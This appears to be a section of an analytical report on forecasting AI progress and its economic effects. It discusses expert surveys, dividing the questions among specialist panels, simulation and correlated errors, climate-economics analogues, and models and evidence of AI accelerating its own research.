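These results contradict economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which compared published forecasts and concluded that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In this view, forecasters differ mainly over how quickly AI will improve, and much less over how quickly companies will adopt it or how well it can replace human work.

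Published forecasts give some support to this view. Cunningham's *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) points out that Daron Acemoglu's forecast of 0.06% extra growth a year and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's of 1% both effectively assume that AI will not improve. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that AI eventually automates everything, and forecast that GDP will triple in 15 years, or about 7.6% growth a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also lists which jobs AI can automate as the first of three questions that explain why such forecasts differ so much.

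Cunningham's claim and the survey's results may both be right, because they concern different people. Academics who publish growth models choose their own assumptions about AI, and some choose assumptions that hardly anyone in the survey would call likely. Everyone in the survey was given the same three scenarios, which left less room for disagreement about capability. Karger and colleagues concede that the scenarios may miss the most extreme beliefs about AI progress. They also suspect that respondents kept their forecasts too close to the historical data shown beside the questions.

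Still, the survey makes it unlikely that the dispute is only about AI's capabilities. Even when told to assume that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, economists did not forecast the explosive growth that some researchers expect. Their median growth forecast for 2050 was 3.5%, and no group came near the 30% a year discussed in the literature.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI specialists and economists, found a similar pattern when it asked a shorter version of the same questions in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but both groups directly forecast 2.5% growth for 2030. The two surveys had different participants, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but the result is what one would expect if beliefs about AI have little influence on economists' growth forecasts.

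Cunningham also noticed that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but fairly flat economic trends. One explanation in the essay is that a smooth median can hide disagreement and uncertainty about future capabilities, which conditional forecasts help reveal.

### Who should answer which half

Every group in the survey answered both halves. Of the 69 economists, 67 came from groups recruited for their work on AI or on growth and technology, so they were a sensible choice for the economic half. The table compares the economists' forecasts for annual growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario with those of the other groups.

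| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of individual forecasts | Median 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 3.0% to 4.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 3.1% to 10.0% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 2.6% to 5.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 4.5% | 3.1% to 7.0% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The economy doubles in 20 years at 3.5% annual growth and in a little over 13 at 5.3%. But the AI experts' forecasts differ more from each other than their median differs from the economists' median. So a panel of AI experts, especially a small one, could give quite different answers depending on who is on it.

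The published answers allow a rough test of assigning the two halves of the question to different groups. If AI experts provide the probabilities, at roughly 38% slow, 47% moderate and 15% rapid, and economists provide the conditional growth forecasts, predicted growth in 2030 is still about 2.5%. Keeping the economists' probabilities but using the AI experts' conditional growth forecasts has a larger effect, raising predicted growth in 2050 from 2.6% to 3.6%. For these questions, an organiser with a limited budget should choose the economic panel more carefully than the AI panel.

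That advice depends on the effects being as small as the economists expect. GATE's default settings, for example, can produce growth above 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. If the rapid scenario meant 20% growth, raising its probability from 14% to 50% would lift the overall forecast from 4.8% to 11.2%, instead of from 2.5% to 2.9%. The importance of the capability forecast therefore depends on the economic forecast, and an organiser needs to look at both to decide how to divide the effort.

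Separate panels would also need more complete scenarios. The current scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not its progress over the next 20 years, so anyone forecasting growth in 2050 has to make their own assumptions about that progress. This may explain part of the difference between the two groups' growth forecasts. Under rapid progress, the AI experts' forecast is only 0.4 points above the economists' in 2030, but 1.8 points above it in 2050. The AI experts may expect the same technology to have larger effects, or they may expect much better AI by then. To find out which, the AI panel could extend each scenario to 2050, with separate capability levels for cognitive work and robotics, before the economists see it.

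## Combining the specialists' answers

A weighted average was enough to combine the economists' growth forecasts, because there were three scenarios, each with one probability. Most components of an AI forecast are quantities that could fall anywhere in a wide range, and analysts usually combine such quantities by simulation.

### How simulation works

Each panel delivers a probability distribution for its own component. A computer then works through four steps:

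1. Draw one value at random from each distribution, so that likely values come up more often.
2. Calculate the result from those values.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count how often each result occurred.

The table shows four invented draws for the opening example, in which the wait is the gap to the threshold divided by yearly growth. Growth and the gap are in orders of magnitude.

| Yearly growth, physical compute | Yearly growth, algorithms | Gap | Wait, years |
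|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Three of the four draws reach the threshold within ten years, which would suggest a probability of 75%, but four draws are far too few. With 10,000 draws, an estimated probability near 50% has a typical error of half a percentage point. More draws reduce this random error, but they don't correct a panel's distribution if it is wrong.

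### What an average leaves out

Skipping the simulation and putting each panel's best estimate into the formula discards the panel's uncertainty. Suppose the hardware panel thinks the largest training run in some future year will use either 10²⁶ or 10³⁰ FLOP, with equal chance, depending on whether a new type of chip works. The threshold is 10²⁹ FLOP, so the chance of reaching it is one half. If the panel passes on only the middle value on a log scale, 10²⁸, the forecast is that AI will not reach the threshold. If it passes on only the ordinary average, about 5 × 10²⁹, the forecast is that AI will reach it.

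Averages also mislead in less extreme cases. If the gap is six orders of magnitude and growth is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, the wait is either 12 years or four. The average wait is eight years, but dividing the gap by the average growth rate gives six.

European institutes made this mistake in RODOS, a computer system they built after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster for managing nuclear emergencies. It joined separate modules, some of which covered the release of radioactive material, its spread through the air and its effects on people. According to Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015), in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, each module passed only its average predictions to the next. Passing full distributions took too much computing, and nobody was sure how to combine the judgements of groups of scientists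 with such different knowledge. Smith, Barons and Leonelli, one of whom had worked on RODOS, call the method "very misleading". Leonelli, Barons and Smith (2018), in *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference*, report that people still do much the same in climate modelling, air pollution research and epidemiology.

The question determines what each panel has to provide, and sometimes an average is enough. Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017), in *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making*, show that ranking a set of policies often takes only a few summaries from each panel, such as averages and variances. Similarly, an analyst needs only the average growth rate from each panel to find how many orders of magnitude effective compute will gain on average over ten years. But to find the chance that it gains at least twelve orders of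 magnitude, the analyst needs both distributions and the relationship between the two growth rates.

### Errors that move together

The simple break-even condition for splitting a question assumed independent errors. More generally, when two estimates have typical errors σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation ρ, the error of their sum is

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The correlation between the two estimates' errors runs from −1, when errors of equal size always cancel out, to +1, when both estimates are always wrong in the same direction. Suppose the hardware and algorithms panels are each uncertain by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and together expect effective compute to grow by one order of magnitude a year. The table shows how the correlation affects the chance of gaining at least 12 orders of magnitude in ten years, if both distributions are bell curves and each growth rate stays constant.

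| Correlation | Error in combined yearly growth | Chance of gaining at least 12 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.13 | 6% |
| 0 | 0.28 | 24% |
| +0.8 | 0.38 | 30% |

The final probability varies fivefold across the rows, even though the panels' answers are the same in each. A positive correlation can make a threshold easier or harder to reach. It lowers the chance from 76% to 70% when the target is eight orders of magnitude, which is less than the panels expect.

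Hardware progress and algorithmic progress could be positively or negatively correlated. An investment boom would pay for more chips and more experiments, so hardware and algorithms would both improve faster than expected. On the other hand, a chip shortage might push researchers to look harder for ways to save compute. A positive correlation seems more likely over a decade, since researchers need compute to test their ideas, but this is a matter of judgement.

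Long-range population projections show how much assumptions about correlation can affect a combined forecast. Rennert, Prest, Pizer and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, discuss earlier scenarios in which the population in 2300 ranged from zero to 86 billion. They think these extremes arose partly because the scenarios implied a perfect correlation between countries, so that fertility was high everywhere or low everywhere. Their own simulation, which lets countries differ, has a 98% range of 1.7 billion to 33.9 billion.

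### Where the correlation comes from

Neither panel can supply the correlation by describing its own component more carefully. The hardware panel's distribution looks the same whether or not algorithms tend to speed up along with chips. The organiser has to ask for additional information, and can do so in several ways.

The most direct method is to ask a conditional question. The organiser could ask the algorithms panel how much more quickly algorithms would improve if physical compute grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year more than expected. If the panel answers 0.16, and each growth rate is uncertain by 0.2, the implied correlation is 0.16 ÷ 0.2 = 0.8. The computer then draws a value for physical compute, adjusts the centre of the algorithms distribution to match, and draws from that distribution. The algorithms panel is the right one to ask because its members know how much their research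 depends on compute, and the hardware panel doesn't need to know anything about algorithms.

Shared scenarios can also account for the correlation between components, without asking anyone to estimate it. Suppose an investment boom and a slump are equally likely. Each panel raises its growth rate by 0.15 in the boom and lowers it by 0.15 in the slump, with a further independent error of 0.13 either way. Each panel's overall error is again about 0.2, but the two growth rates now have a correlation of 0.57, and the error of their sum is 0.35 instead of the 0.28 it would be if they were independent. The method works only if both panels imagine the same boom, and it misses anything that links the components within a scenario.

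Forecasters can estimate the correlation from data if there is a long record. Rennert and colleagues needed growth forecasts for individual countries up to 2300, but thought it impractical to ask economists how every country's growth relates to every other's. They asked only about the OECD, a group of richer countries, and took the links between countries from a statistical model of 113 economies over 118 years. AI forecasters have a much shorter record, so they probably have to rely more on conditional questions and scenarios.

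### Conditions for a coherent forecast

Smith, Leonelli, Barons and their colleagues have developed a formal theory of forecasts by several panels. They imagine a single person, the "supraBayesian", who adopts each panel's beliefs about that panel's subject. The combined forecast is coherent if this person could hold all those beliefs at once and revise them given new evidence as a rational individual would.

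Before making any estimates, the panels have to agree on the variables, which variables depend on which, and who is responsible for each. In a small example by Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith, doctors and public health experts estimate health, teachers and school representatives estimate educational attainment, sociologists estimate social cohesion, and politicians and policymakers estimate costs. Everybody then accepts the responsible panel's answer, even if they would have given a different one. AI forecasters would have trouble reaching the initial agreement, because no panel is obviously responsible for the compute requirement, and people who would leave chip prices to a hardware panel may still deny that a compute threshold determines when transformative AI arrives.

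A system is *adequate* if the panels' answers are enough to calculate the result. Smith and colleagues give the example of one panel that estimates how often food becomes poisonous and another that studies quality control. Suppose 50 of 100 samples are poisonous and 50 of the 100 would get past the checks. If each panel sees only its own total and the organiser assumes independence, the organiser will calculate a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance that a sample is poisonous and gets through. But the full results might show that only five samples were poisonous and would get through, which makes the chance about 5%. The system becomes adequate if the second panel instead estimates how often *poisonous* food gets through. That happens with 5 of the 50 poisonous samples, or 10%, so the organiser can calculate 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%.

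Adequacy is not enough if the panels work separately and keep revising their estimates. Leonelli, Barons and Smith prove that, once everyone agrees on the structure, four further conditions guarantee that the combined forecast is coherent. A panel's "parameters" are the numbers it is uncertain about, such as how fast algorithms improve for a given amount of compute.

| Condition | Meaning | How an AI forecast could break it |
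|---|---|---|
| Delegable | All relevant evidence is either common knowledge or in the hands of the panel responsible for that subject | A hardware expert knows how a company trains its models but has promised not to tell the algorithms panel |
| Separately informed | The evidence a panel collects bears only on its own parameters | A new model's test scores depend on both its compute and its algorithms |
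| Cutting | No panel has used evidence that another panel would also want to use | The hardware and algorithms panels both revise their estimates after seeing those scores |
| Commonly separated | Given what everyone knows, learning one panel's parameters would not change anyone's view of another's | A boom attracts money to chip factories and talented people to AI research |

The last condition applies only to the parameters, not to the quantities themselves. Algorithmic progress can therefore depend on compute, as long as the algorithms panel gives a separate distribution for each level of compute. This accounts for the effects of a boom that come from extra experiments, but not those that come from extra researchers, unless the panels also condition on investment.

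Evidence that bears on two components at once is harder to handle, and it is very common in AI. For example, companies often publish a new model's test scores without saying how much compute they used. Suppose the panels expected physical compute to have grown by 0.57 orders of magnitude last year and algorithms to have added 0.48, for a total of 1.05, with an uncertainty of 0.2 on each component. A new model's scores then show that the total was 1.25. If each panel raises its own estimate by the full 0.20, the combined estimate rises to 1.45. If each panel adds only half, the combined estimate is correct, but treating the revised distributions as independent still gives it an uncertainty of 0.2, even though the total is now known. Assuming independence ignores the fact that if compute grew more than the panels think, algorithms must have improved less.

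An organiser could withhold the scores from both panels and use them at the end, by discarding the simulated draws that don't match them. This gives a coherent answer, but it links the two components, so the panels can no longer safely revise them separately. Leonelli, Barons and Smith prove that panels can keep working independently after new data arrives only if the data's implications split into a separate part for each panel.

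The theory's other remedy is to restrict the evidence panels can use. Smith and colleagues suggest rules like those for systematic reviews in medicine, which exclude studies of doubtful quality or relevance. A panel might have to leave out an unpublished study it finds convincing because the organiser could not defend it to outsiders. For AI forecasts, this could be a serious loss, since some of the best evidence about algorithms is unpublished. Meeting all the theory's conditions makes a forecast coherent, but the forecast can still be badly wrong if the panels' judgments are poor.

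### Nine panels for food security

The most developed example comes from British food policy. In *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK*, Barons, Fonseca and colleagues (2020) mapped 16 variables that affect whether households can afford to eat properly, and divided them among nine panels. In their plan, the weather panel informs the food supply panel, which informs the food costs panel. An economy panel informs the panels on oil prices, living costs and income. Household income and food costs then determine two outcomes recorded in public statistics: hospital admissions with malnutrition and the share of pupils the government classifies as disadvantaged.

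Some causes affect more than one panel's subject. Flooding, for example, can ruin crops and block the roads used to take food to shops. If the production and distribution panels each made their own assumption about floods, the combined forecast could be inconsistent. Barons and colleagues recommend giving flood risk to a separate panel and having the other panels use its probability distribution as an input. An AI forecast could likewise use a separate panel for investment, or for the risk of a war that cuts off the supply of chips.

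Each panel's output also has to match the input the next panel needs. If one panel forecasts by region and the next needs national figures, somebody has to build a small model to convert one to the other. The network also can't contain loops within one time step, which is a problem for forecasting AI if better systems speed up the research that produces them.

So far the system is a proof of concept. Barons and colleagues filled in the models for all nine panels themselves, fitting simple regressions to public data for 2008 to 2018. They could then compare policies using a score that is lower when malnutrition and disadvantage are lower. The score was 0.240 with everything unchanged, 0.281 with a 25% rise in food costs, and 0.209 with a 25% fall.

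Those directions are sensible, but the fitted equations leave out part of the plan. The weather panel's variable, the number of days with frost, appears in no other panel's equation. Food production depends on GDP and imports instead, and real crop experts would probably have objected to that. The example therefore shows how to connect panels, but it gives no evidence that using them makes a forecast more accurate.

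### The social cost of carbon

Climate economists have used panels of real specialists for a calculation with a similar structure. The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and US government agencies have used it to decide whether regulations are worth their cost. For years the government calculated it by pooling the results of three integrated assessment models, which combine a simple model of the climate with one of the economy.

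The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) recommended taking the calculation apart. Each of the three models had its own climate component, and these behaved differently even when the government gave them the same figure for how much the planet warms in the long run. If the differences had represented competing scientific views, averaging the models would have been a reasonable way to reflect uncertainty. In fact they came from uncoordinated choices by the models' developers. The committee proposed a single framework with four modules, each drawing on its own discipline:

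1. population, economic output and emissions
2. the climate's response to emissions
3. the damage done by climate change
4. discounting, which converts future damage into a present value

AI forecasters who average several timeline models should probably worry that the spread between the models may reflect different habits among modellers rather than real disagreement about AI.

The committee called the potential neglect of feedbacks the "main disadvantage" of working in modules. For example, climate damage could shrink the economy, which would reduce emissions, and hotter weather could lead people to buy more air conditioners, which would increase energy use. The National Academies advised the government to follow research on these effects and include any that significantly changed the result. That rule is sensible, but someone has to model a feedback to find out whether it is large enough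 to include.

GIVE, a model released in 2022, followed much of this advice. Rennert and colleagues describe how specialists contributed to its first module. Nine demographers reviewed a statistical projection of world population up to 2300. They agreed that its range was too narrow and suggested lowering the bottom of the range for world fertility in 2300 from 1.66 to 1.2 children per woman. The modellers widened the range in response. Ten growth economists each gave an interview of about two hours. They answered 11 calibration questions, which the organisers scored by Cooke's method, and then gave five percentiles for income per person in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

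Another survey covered emissions. Richer societies may use more energy, so Rennert and colleagues made the survey's carbon dioxide forecasts conditional on economic growth, as the National Academies had advised. The dataset published for *The Social Cost of Carbon* is a good example of an interface between modules because it contains 10,000 simulated draws rather than averages. Each draw is a possible future with its own population, economy and emissions. GIVE's later modules can take one draw at a time, which preserves the links between them.

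Keeping the specialists' answers linked matters a great deal for discounting. The preferred discount rate in GIVE is 0.2% plus 1.24 times the growth rate of consumption per person, because a dollar of damage matters less to richer people. With 2% growth, the rate is 2.68%, and $100 of damage a century from now counts as $7 today. With 0.5% growth, the rate is 0.82%, and the same damage counts as $44. If the two futures are equally likely, the average is about $26, but a modeller who received only the average growth rate of 1.25% would get $18.

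GIVE's preferred estimate was $185 a tonne, compared with the official figure of $51 at the time. Its developers could also trace the increase by replacing the parts of an older model one at a time. The older model gave $44. New climate and socioeconomic components, with a new discounting method, raised this to $59, and new damage estimates raised it to $80. Lowering the near-term discount rate from 3% to 2% added the rest, nearly three quarters of the total increase, though the exact shares depend on the order of the changes. The same breakdown would help someone decide which panel of an AI forecast should get more funding.

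GIVE subtracts climate damage in a later module, so the economists were supposed to forecast growth as if there were no further climate change. The interviews showed that only two of the ten adjusted their figures for this, mostly by small amounts. Several others said that climate change was a main reason for their low-growth forecasts but that they couldn't separate it from everything else, so some of the damage may be counted twice. An AI forecast that asks economists for growth without further AI progress, and then adds the effect of AI, would similarly risk counting some of AI's boost to growth twice. When the ten economists explained what could cause high growth, they mentioned rapid technological progress most often.

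The US Environmental Protection Agency also adopted the modular approach, and its replies to peer reviewers, EPA (2023), record the main objection to it. One reviewer, Fisher-Vanden, accepted the choice but pointed out that modellers can replace a module only with one that has the same structure. A better model might capture a feedback by covering several steps at once, and so could not replace any single module. EPA replied that researchers could add components to connect the existing modules, and left better treatment of feedbacks for future work. An AI forecast with separate modules for compute and algorithms would have the same difficulty with a model in which each drives the other.

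## Modelling feedback between components

In AI development, compute and algorithms drive each other, and both depend on how capable AI already is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. AI also does part of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

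Capable AI also brings in money for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Investors still fund much of AI companies' spending, so that spending depends as much on what investors expect of AI as on what AI earns.

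These links form feedback loops, in which a component's output later changes its own inputs. An algorithms panel that gives a single growth rate for the next ten years has to guess how much future AI will help algorithms researchers. Modelling these loops requires the panel to give a rule instead, describing how algorithmic progress would change if AI or compute changed. A computer can then apply every panel's rule one step at a time, so that this year's AI affects next year's research.

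### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model added these loops to Cotra's approach. It keeps a compute requirement like hers for AI that can do everything, but it also covers the period before that, when AI can do only some of the work. Davidson split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. The key new input is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. The software loop runs as follows:

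1. Effective compute determines what share of research tasks AI can do.
2. That share, together with the compute available for experiments and for running AI, determines how much research gets done.
3. More research raises software efficiency, and with it effective compute, though each gain is harder to find than the last. The loop then starts again.

Investment adds another loop, because people pay for more chips as AI becomes more useful. Epoch AI's GATE later treated automated research in much the same way.

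As an invented example, suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude wide, and physical compute and algorithms each close it by half an order of magnitude a year at first. Each order of magnitude lets AI do another 20% of the tasks. Every task is essential, and people concentrate on those that AI can't do yet. When AI does 80% of the tasks, people have a quarter as many left as when it did 20%, so research goes four times as fast.

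| Research tasks AI can do | Research speed | Yearly growth, algorithms | Yearly growth, total | Years to next order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.40 |

The gap closes in 2.9 years instead of the four that the starting rates imply. In the table, algorithms improve in proportion to research speed. This is a generous assumption, because AI doesn't make experiments run faster. If algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of research speed, the gap closes in 3.4 years. In both cases most of the acceleration comes near the end, so a forecaster who watched only the first year would not see it.

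### When a loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out when a loop like this can keep accelerating on its own, with no growth in compute or human staff. The answer depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. The basic version of their model has three:

- *a*, the response of new algorithmic improvements to the efficiency already achieved
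- *b*, the response of new improvements to AI capability
- *c*, the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms affect further research directly, through *a*, and also by making AI more capable, through *c* and then *b*. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so progress accelerates by itself when

a + b × c > 1.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the flow of new improvements divided by the existing level. If the level rises by 1% and the flow rises by only 0.8%, the growth rate falls.

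Suppose one panel puts *a* at 0.4 and another puts *c* at 0.8. If a third panel puts *b* at 0.5, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 15% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. If the third panel says 0.9 instead, the total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12, and each doubling takes 8% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, all the later ones, however many, would fit into about six years. Real elasticities would change long before efficiency became infinite, but changing the third panel's estimate alone still produces a very different forecast for the decade.

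Passing on an average is especially risky here. If the third panel thinks 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely, its average is 0.7 and the total is 0.96, so the combined forecast is that progress fizzles. But the panel's estimates imply an even chance that progress accelerates.

A loop that "fizzles" because it is too weak to sustain itself can still triple the pace of algorithmic progress for as long as people keep adding compute and researchers. The condition for fizzling holds compute and staff fixed, but in reality both are growing. When they grow steadily, the long-run growth of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − total). Without help from AI, the total is 0.4, which gives 1.67. A total of 0.8 gives 5, which is three times as much.

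A loop that passes the test may not pass it for long. Cunningham and colleagues describe several resources whose shortage could weaken it, including human judgement, data and compute for experiments. Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training involves two processes that each use one unit of compute, and AI is good at improving only the second. Cutting the second's compute use by a factor of a thousand reduces the total from 2 units to 1.001, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

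### How strong the loop is now

To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Tripling effective compute adds about seven points. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so each tripling of efficiency has needed a tripling of effort. For the loop to sustain itself, seven extra points of capability would have to triple research effort on their own, which means about 15% more effort for each point.

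Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI has actually contributed about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes people's productivity, which is only one part of research effort. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the most recent points have probably contributed more than the early ones.

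The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of algorithmic progress of tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, this estimate lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9%, so the loop would already sustain itself. Combining these two growth rates may be wrong, because research effort has probably grown faster in the years when algorithms did. But a team that took the rates from different specialists could easily make this mistake without noticing.

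Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides the same loop differently, separating capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, whereas if only capability improves, a fixed supply of compute has to cover more tasks. Standard growth models instead treat research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

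Capability and efficiency therefore each have their own return, the number of times they double when cumulative research effort doubles. Both returns have to be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. In the formula *a* + *b* × *c*, a strong link can make up for a weak one, but in Tadepalli's model a high return on one can't make up for a return below 1 on the other. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95% ranges of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations.

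A figure so close to half is little help in predicting what will happen, but the simulations show which input matters most. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Cunningham's calculation also depends on algorithmic efficiency, so a sponsor who can fund only one panel should probably fund one on efficiency progress.

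### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop is already running comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

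The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

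Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An algorithms panel would have to accept the figure from METR, ignore it, or recruit members who had seen the data but could not discuss it.

The doubling describes capability as a whole, so the components must have changed by different amounts. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards through the components. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

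- If hardware and algorithms each used to contribute half of the growth in effective compute, and hardware keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra's range is two to three times.
- Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute hasn't sped up, labour has to rise by the square of the gain, or four to nine times.
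- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more help than reaching it. Cotra suggests that AI may now be multiplying researchers' labour about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally put the figure at about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If experiments matter more, even a tenfold gain in labour would not be enough.

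METR's finding does not contradict the 9% estimate. Sixteen points at 15% each would multiply research effort roughly tenfold. Under Cotra's assumption that research effort rises with the square root of labour, a twelvefold gain in labour multiplies it only about 3.5-fold. A loop below the threshold could also produce the acceleration that METR measured. In the earlier example, a loop with a total of 0.8 eventually triples the pace of algorithmic progress, the top of Cotra's range, but would still fizzle if compute and staff stopped growing.

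The words "well-specified tasks" matter for the next component. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The research loop needs only narrow abilities. An economics panel given Anthropic's doubled rate of progress might apply it to broad abilities that are improving more slowly.

### Algorithms that work only at scale

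The definition of effective compute assumes that an algorithmic improvement multiplies a developer's compute by the same factor, however much compute the developer has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to identify the inventions behind an earlier study's estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

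One study removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings gave 21.7, but the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9, so gains don't simply multiply even within the algorithms component. Including published estimates for inventions the study couldn't test still left the total below 100.

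Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The Transformer, which dates from 2017, underlies today's language models and replaced the older LSTM. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2017 gives about 77 times less. The advantage kept growing with compute, and when the researchers extended it to the larger amounts used in 2023, they could account for most of the missing progress.

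| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352 |
| Balancing model size and training data better | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two depend on scale, and in log terms they make up 88% of the total. For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been as little as 20-fold. If an algorithms panel had measured progress in small experiments and passed on a 20-fold gain, its estimate would have been too low by a factor of about 170 for the largest developers. A panel could just as easily make the opposite error by measuring rapid progress at the largest scale and applying that rate to a future in which compute has stopped growing.

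The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with one further improvement, which doubles efficiency at every size. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it is always exactly twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so progress measured against them is zero.

These results rely on a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards. Better settings for the LSTMs might also have narrowed their gap with the Transformers. Raising or lowering the estimated difference between the two designs' trends by 25% still left the scale-dependent inventions with most of the gains. The total of 3,360 is also a factor of 6.5 below 22,000. Better training data, which the experiments did not cover,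 may explain some of that shortfall. The results include nothing after 2023.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that capability is not simply compute multiplied by algorithmic quality. In the extreme alternative they give, capability equals compute times the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. If both are 100, capability is 10,000, and raising algorithmic quality to 1,000 changes nothing until compute rises too. Under this formula, automating research would achieve little without more chips.

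But they also offer another explanation for the evidence. Perhaps researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale because growing compute made those the ones worth looking for. If developers expected to be short of compute for years, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. This is hard to test against history, because compute has grown throughout the period. Either way, an algorithms panel needs to know how much compute to assume. If this explanation is right, it also needs to know how much compute developers *expect* to have, since that determines what they look for.

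### The cost of a compute slowdown

The authors of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimated how much such a link could delay AI. Under their assumptions, the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, is proportional to the growth of compute:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth).

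If compute grew half as fast, a horizon that used to double every seven months would double every 14. In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. On that path, AI that can do month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer for reliable AI because it has further to go, so more of its progress falls in the slow period.

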